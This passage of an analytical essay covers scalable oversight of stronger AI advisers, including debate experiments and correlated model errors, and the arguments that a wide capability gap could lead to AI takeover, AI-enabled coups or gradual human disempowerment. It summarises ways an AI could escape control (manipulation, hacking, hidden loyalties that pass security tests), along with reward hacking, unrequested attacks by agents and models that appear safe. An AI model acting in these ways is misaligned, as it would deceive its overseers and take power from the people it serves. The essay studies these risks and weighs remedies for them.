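The first two cases are the most promising ones for relying on a cleverer adviser. Barak and Edelman similarly expect that people with AI tools could prove far more software secure than they can now. With the pension reform, a correct calculation may make a doubtful assumption seem more credible. A minister can ask for the assumptions and the calculation separately, and have the costs recalculated under assumptions she chooses.

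### Rival advisers

A second adviser can reduce a large problem to one that a less capable judge can check. Suppose an official has to approve a thousand-page contract, and the company's lawyer assures her that it contains no unusual risks. She can't confirm that without reading all of it. A rival lawyer who earns a fee for finding problems might point to clause 412, which lets the company double its price after three years. She can verify this by reading the clause, even if she trusts neither lawyer.

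In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition of this kind can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the choice she would make with full information, if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed and she can verify what they report. The listener in the example of the fund manager's record could not verify the stories she heard, and a rival's best reply to a false story was another false story.

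The rival must also be good enough to find the problem. If he misses clause 412, the official may be worse off than with no rival, because his silence will reassure her. A rival who gains by raising false alarms can waste her time, but she can discourage this by paying only for problems that turn out to be real.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems as rival advisers. A debate goes as follows:

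1. A person asks a question that is too hard for her to answer.
2. Two AI systems give answers.
3. They take turns to make short statements, in which each can support its own answer or attack the other's.
4. After a fixed number of turns, the person decides which system gave more true and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and both use the result to improve.

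The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If so, both systems do best by telling the truth, and the person needs to judge only the final point on which the systems disagree.

The queen sacrifice shows why this might save so much work. One system defends the sacrifice, and the other chooses the reply it thinks refutes it. They continue until the result is clear, so the judge sees one line with ten replies instead of 590 trillion lines. Irving and colleagues described this in terms of computational complexity. With a single adviser, a judge with limited time can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof she can check quickly. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes determining who wins many kinds of games.

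Real debaters make mistakes. If the sceptic in the chess example misses the one reply that refutes the sacrifice, the judge sees a convincing win and approves a blunder. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win using about as much computation as its opponent. This mathematical result doesn't show that the systems people actually train will behave this way.

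The 2018 paper also included a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Given six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters with opposing answers chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story, and a judge who had not read it had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could quote passages, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more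 persuasive.

In both experiments, however, the judge mainly lacked information. The judges in Khan's experiment could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same facts as the debaters but less ability. Debate did better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the text, and the results on the other tasks were mixed. So there is much stronger evidence that debate can make up for an information asymmetry than that it can make up for a cognitive one.

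In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge politically controversial claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate between two AI advisers were about 10% more accurate than those who had only one adviser. The gain was smaller for people who were initially sceptical of mainstream views. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseen system and its weaker overseer grows. How quickly success declines depends on the task.

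### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Debate fails if both systems believe the same falsehood, because neither will challenge it. This may happen often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

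*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that as models improve, their mistakes become more alike. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves.

A checker is less useful when it shares the adviser's mistakes. Suppose an adviser makes 100 mistakes. A checker that misses a fifth of them, regardless of their cause, leaves 20. If the checker instead shares half of the adviser's mistakes and misses a fifth of the rest, it leaves 50 + 10 = 60. A less able checker that misses two fifths but makes different mistakes would leave only 40. An overseer may therefore do better with a weaker checker of a different kind than with the best available model.

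People can still be that checker in some cases. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes using AI to build a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, during which three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept trying new ways to prove them. A person showed they were false by constructing counterexamples, which anyone could then check.

### Help for citizens, courts and legislatures

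How trustworthy a helper needs to be depends on what its user asks it to do. A tenant can ask an AI model whether her lease lets the landlord keep her deposit, and then read the clause it points to. If the model replies that nothing in the lease should worry her, she has no clause to check and has to trust it. She would be wise to avoid a model supplied by the landlord and to ask for the worst clauses rather than whether the lease is safe, though even an honest list may be incomplete.

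Lawyers and judges have already failed to make easy checks on AI output. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors, after members of their staff had used AI to help draft them. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a decision exists, so these failures happened because people didn't check, rather than because of a cognitive gap. It is harder to tell whether a brief has left out a decision that would help the other side. Courts rely on the opposing lawyer to find it, but this protection weakens if both lawyers use the same model and it fails to find that decision.

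In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, did not tell his colleagues until after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The text was short enough for every member to read and judge, so its origin may have mattered little. It would matter more if ChatGPT had written a 900-page finance bill, because most members would rely on a summary, perhaps from the same model, instead of reading the bill.

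The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in 2024 because of security concerns, but in September 2025 it announced that it would offer Copilot to as many as 6,000 of them. An assistant like this could help a small office question an agency with thousands of specialists, for example by listing every place where a draft rule departs from the law that authorises it. Staff could confirm each listed departure by comparing two passages, but they could not confirm that the list was complete. If the agency had drafted the rule with the same assistant, the list might omit the same departures the agency had missed. A committee could reduce this risk by using another company's model, inviting the agency's opponents to look for more departures, and testing the assistant on old rules whose faults a court has already found.

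## The argument that a large gap could be catastrophic

A committee that checks its AI assistant against another company's model assumes that the other model is about as good. If one system or one company were far ahead of everyone else, nobody could provide that check. Some writers on AI safety argue that a gap this wide could end in catastrophe, meaning that most people would permanently lose control over their future and might die. Their arguments differ, but most have roughly these premises:

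1. Some agents will come to reason far better than all others.
2. The gap will give them power over resources and decisions.
3. Checks on that power will weaken as the gap grows.
4. The stronger agents' aims will diverge from everyone else's.
5. The result will be hard to reverse.

All five premises have to be true, so someone who finds each one likely may still doubt the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each it is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to very large disagreements about the risk, though even a 3% chance of an irreversible loss would be high.

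### Takeover by AI systems

The best-known version of the argument concerns a gap between AI systems and humanity as a whole. In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special. In a later book of the same title, Bostrom (2016) adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that people could end up in the same position relative to machines.

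According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom picks out six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition
- manipulating people, for example to win support or escape their control
- hacking, which could bring it computers and money
- inventing technology, such as weapons and surveillance systems
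- earning money

These abilities are superpowers only relative to those of other agents, since hacking would give nobody an advantage if everyone could do it equally well. One superpower may also lead to the others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. Barak and Edelman's argument about chaos applies only to planning for distant goals, so it doesn't cover hacking, where the attacker finds out within hours whether an attack has worked.

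In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this reasoning the "second species argument". In his version, people build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, the systems pursue large-scale goals of their own that conflict with human ones, and they gain control of humanity's future. The systems could do this without hating anyone, just as people clear forests without hating the gorillas that live there.

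Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. They expect a superintelligence to use the world's resources for purposes that leave no room for people. They don't claim to know how it would win, much as a club player can't predict which moves Stockfish will use to beat him. But the handicap games suggest that confidence in the stronger side's victory should depend on how large an advantage the weaker side starts with.

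### Seizure of power by a few people

AI could also be dangerous because it obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. The paper is about AI that surpasses the top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

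A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom can report it or refuse to take part. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot with 100 helpers has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with 60% for a plot with 10. AI could reduce the number of helpers needed by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey only them. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that military robots, for example, pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup.

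In each case the AI does what somebody wants, so better methods of making AI obey would not prevent the coup and might help it. A reader's comment in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would make a takeover by AI easier, because they would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could hardly use other people to keep those systems under control.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses economics to argue that a similar danger exists. He presents it as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that may well not happen, and thinks AI of roughly human ability would be enough to cause it. In his scenario, a few companies control much of the world's cognitive labour and can punish a country or firm by cutting off its access. Production and military strength also no longer depend on population size. Elites no longer need other people's work, so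 they have less reason to pay for public education or accept democratic limits.

Carvalho adds that people who compete with AI may give up learning difficult skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. The gap would then widen because unaided people would get worse as AI improved.

### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a plot or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. Workers can strike, and a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep them healthy and productive. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to.

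Competition pushes everyone in this direction, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop the process.

People might not notice their share of the economy shrinking, because they could be getting richer at the same time. Pay for human work makes up about 60% of the American economy. If that pay grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 10%, workers would earn about twice as much after 25 years, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

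The three versions need the premises in different forms:

| Premise | Takeover by AI | Coup using AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agents reason far better | AI far surpasses people and their institutions | AI surpasses top experts in a few fields, and only a small group can use it | AI is cheaper or better at most work |
| The gap gives them power | AI has to acquire power | The group usually has some power already | People hand power over, one decision at a time |
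| Checks weaken | Overseers can't understand or stop the AI | Plotters no longer need people who could refuse | Workers and taxpayers lose their leverage |
| Aims diverge | Training gives AI the wrong aims | Leaders want power for themselves | Competition rewards results that harm people |
| The result is hard to reverse | AI prevents correction | AI defends the new rulers | Nobody can run things without AI |

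The three versions describe risks that share some causes, so the risks can't simply be added together. Very slow progress in AI would make all three less likely. But evidence against one may not weaken the case for another. Proof that AI systems would always obey their owners would remove most of the worry about an AI takeover but none of the worry about a coup.

### How wide the gap is in December 2026

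The clearest sign of a growing gap is the difference between companies' internal AI models and those the public can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. For example, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the companies' internal debates, and many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

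METR, which also measures the length of tasks AI can finish, spent 11 weeks studying how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results, published on 5 November 2026. The scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Human researchers were still in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant.

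In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, though people may be poor judges of their own productivity. Even if they were right, these individual gains had only about doubled the company's overall progress, so other things, perhaps including the time experiments take, must still limit the research.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates from METR's data that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about five points on the index between late February and late September 2026.

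As progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, three months bring almost as much progress as six months did before. Early access to a model can also bring commercial advantages. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding system Codex, on the effect of having the model Astra before the public did. He said it made the company so much more productive that it moved some of its plans forward by six months.

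The gap is not yet as wide as the argument about AI takeover requires. According to Mills, even the internal models don't surpass people in virtually every field. Amodei acknowledges, in an essay reported on in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that no current model can build its successor without human help. But AI has overtaken people in parts of mathematics and programming, and companies are using those abilities to build better AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that research-related abilities are also becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell how large the gap is.

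### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Much of this evidence comes from companies that benefit if people think their products are powerful. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, less than two weeks before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for new laws to slow AI development. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that rules aimed only at the largest AI developers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

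That is a good reason to distrust claims that only the companies can check, but several important claims don't depend on the companies' word. Lean organisations certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and independent platforms score the forecasting contests. The employees who spoke to Mills were criticising their own companies' plans. A company can also have a selfish reason to say something true. Le Pogam's objection is stronger against particular laws than against the claim that the gap is growing.

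### Whether intelligence brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but better technology and institutions have given people far more power. A brilliant AI system with no money, legal rights or access to machinery could do little until somebody gave it these things, and companies can restrict what they give.

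*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three different ways, including as the ability to do most of the mental tasks people can do and as a quantity that can be measured on a single scale. If the meaning changes between premises, evidence for one may not support the next. For example, proving theorems does not show that a system could win a war or an election.

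Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since matched top forecasters over periods of a few months but haven't clearly overtaken them. They have also out-argued champion debaters in paid conversations, though this didn't involve getting anyone to act against their own interests. The limits on AI's advantage are therefore further away than they may have looked in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that such limits exist.

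The objection that intelligence is not the same as power is strongest against the idea of an AI takeover, because the AI would start from a weak position and have to acquire power. Hacking is the main difficulty for this objection, because a skilled hacker can gain access that nobody meant to give. The objection is weaker against a coup, because a head of state who uses AI already commands an army. It is also a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to give AI systems money and authority willingly.

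### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

If several companies have equally good AI, each can expose the others' mistakes, and none can impose its will on everyone. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By Bostrom's relative standard, none of these companies has a superpower yet.

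The balance may not last if AI starts to improve itself quickly. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson estimates a 50% chance that this happens within five years and suggests that it could compress ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a company three months ahead would lead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Rivals might not know how far behind they were, because better algorithms don't require visible new data centres.

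Competition also works only as a check on the competitors. Rival AI companies might prevent one another from seizing a country while all replacing workers as fast as possible. More competition may worsen gradual disempowerment, since a company that slows down to keep people involved loses business. When overseers rely on rival models that share blind spots, the checks can fail together.

### Whether aims would diverge

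The premise about aims is hardest to assess for AI systems and easiest for people. Developers reward models during training for passing tests, and capable models sometimes learn to get the reward without doing the task the test was meant to check. In 2026, groups of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These failures show that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers want, but not that a future system would have lasting goals of its own that were hostile to people.

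Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, examine them and hold them back when something looks wrong. He believes that with the right choices it can be very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and doesn't explain how he would find out if he were wrong. That criticism is fair, because a developer's confidence is least useful when its models are good at appearing safe.

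Even someone who was sure that AI systems would remain obedient would have reason to worry about a large gap. Ambitious people have seized power throughout history, so we don't need a new theory of how aims go wrong to explain why someone might attempt a coup. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone having bad aims.

### Whether there would be time to turn back

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make good use of it. Safety rules slow the process further in fields such as medicine. If they are right, people will see many small failures before a large one and can adjust. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, is much more worried about AI than they are, but agrees that it hasn't yet fully automated any white-collar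 job.

But AI has spread very quickly among the people who build it. Liberty reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to delay a dangerous system that a company built and used internally.

Slow adoption is more relevant to gradual disempowerment, which takes place through the wider economy. It gives people time to act, but they also have to want to. Suppose a tax office replaces its staff with AI over 20 years. It could easily reverse the change in the third year, when most of the staff still know the work. By the twentieth year, the experienced staff would have retired and nobody would have trained replacements. No emergency would have made it seem urgent to stop the change.

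### Delays before a model helps build the next

Amodei's plan of November 2026 addresses how fast the gap could grow. It would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, a qualified agency could extend it, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security.

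Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 60 days and has just finished model 5. With a 14-day wait, it starts work on model 6 with the help of model 4 and can add model 5 after two weeks. With a 90-day wait, it starts with model 3, can add model 4 after a month, and can't use model 5 until after it has finished model 6. With the longer wait, the company can keep training, but each advance takes longer to speed up the next.

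The plan leaves important details open. If the wait applied only to much more capable models, a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps, unless the law counted the steps together. Amodei also wants a government agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't propose values for those thresholds. The wait would also restrict only one use of a model, so during those 90 days its owner could still use it for lobbying or business strategy while nobody else had anything as good.

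Some politicians want to go further. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might overtake democracies and because AI promises great benefits. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait too, it would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of six to twelve months. Amodei would therefore combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

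Whoever enforces a delay also gains power. Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a lot about making AI safe but nothing about making the officials who would control it safe. Davidson and colleagues' warning about heads of state makes this a serious point. An agency that could stop every private company but not the president's own AI project would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but increase the danger of a coup.

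### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The arrangement is based on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises, including a promise to wait, and could look for problems during training as well as in the finished model.

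METR's separate study of Anthropic shows what such access can and can't achieve. Its researchers saw internal data, interviewed staff and told the public about an acceleration that wasn't visible from public models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

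Both sides have a point, and the conflict will probably recur because the facts that explain why a company is moving fast are often the ones that would help its competitors. The public could trust the evaluators' summary more if several independent teams saw the same evidence or a legislative committee could read it in private.

Evaluators mainly reduce the information asymmetry between the company and everyone else. They do less to reduce the cognitive gap between people and the models. An evaluator working inside the company can read a model's training records, but may be no better than the company's own staff at recognising a model's deception.

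### Wider access

The most direct way to narrow the gap between a company and the public is to let the public use the same models. Patel would change Amodei's waiting period so that a company had to release a model publicly at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Outsiders could then study the models, prepare for their effects and use them to check what the companies were doing.

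One objection is that this would also spread dangerous abilities, since a model that can find security holes for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. Patel accepts that companies should first add safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research. But he argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is even less suitable for building its successor, because before trusting it with that job a company has to solve all the problems it would have to solve for a public release, and others too.

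This argument is convincing about dangers from the model but less so about dangers from its users. Suppose one person in ten million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help and could get past its safeguards. Among a billion users there would be about 100 such people, while among 5,000 employees there would almost certainly be none. A company could therefore have a good reason to keep a model internal even if it was sure the model had no harmful aims. Patel's rule would then stop the company from using that model to build another, which he would probably see as an advantage.

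Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest AI systems with several parties and having governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A parliament, a supreme court and the main opposition party could have the same model as the government without a public release. This would help against a coup because the people who need to notice one would not be at a disadvantage.

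Companies have begun to release their strongest models in stages. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected cybersecurity workers. The companies choose who gets early access, using criteria that outsiders can't audit. They have good reasons to give it first to people who defend computer networks, but no commercial reason to include a committee that might regulate them.

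Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which would keep a few companies from controlling most of the world's AI. But by his own account, only the danger from concentrated ownership depends on how easily rivals can catch up. Even if a hundred companies sold AI that replaced workers, elites could still stop needing other people's work. Giving citizens a share of the income from AI would probably help more against that danger, as long as the people who controlled AI could not take that share away.

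### Raising human ability

People could try to become more intelligent themselves instead of holding AI back. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that this might produce researchers who could make a superintelligence safe. Its advantage over wider access to AI is that the ability belongs to the person, and no company can switch it off.

Biological enhancement is slow compared with AI development. Choosing among ten embryos might add about four IQ points, and a child born in 2027 will not turn 18 until 2045. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. Unless a much faster method appears, biological enhancement could help only if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI for decades, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Enhancement might also give a small group of people the same kind of advantage over everyone else that makes a coup possible.
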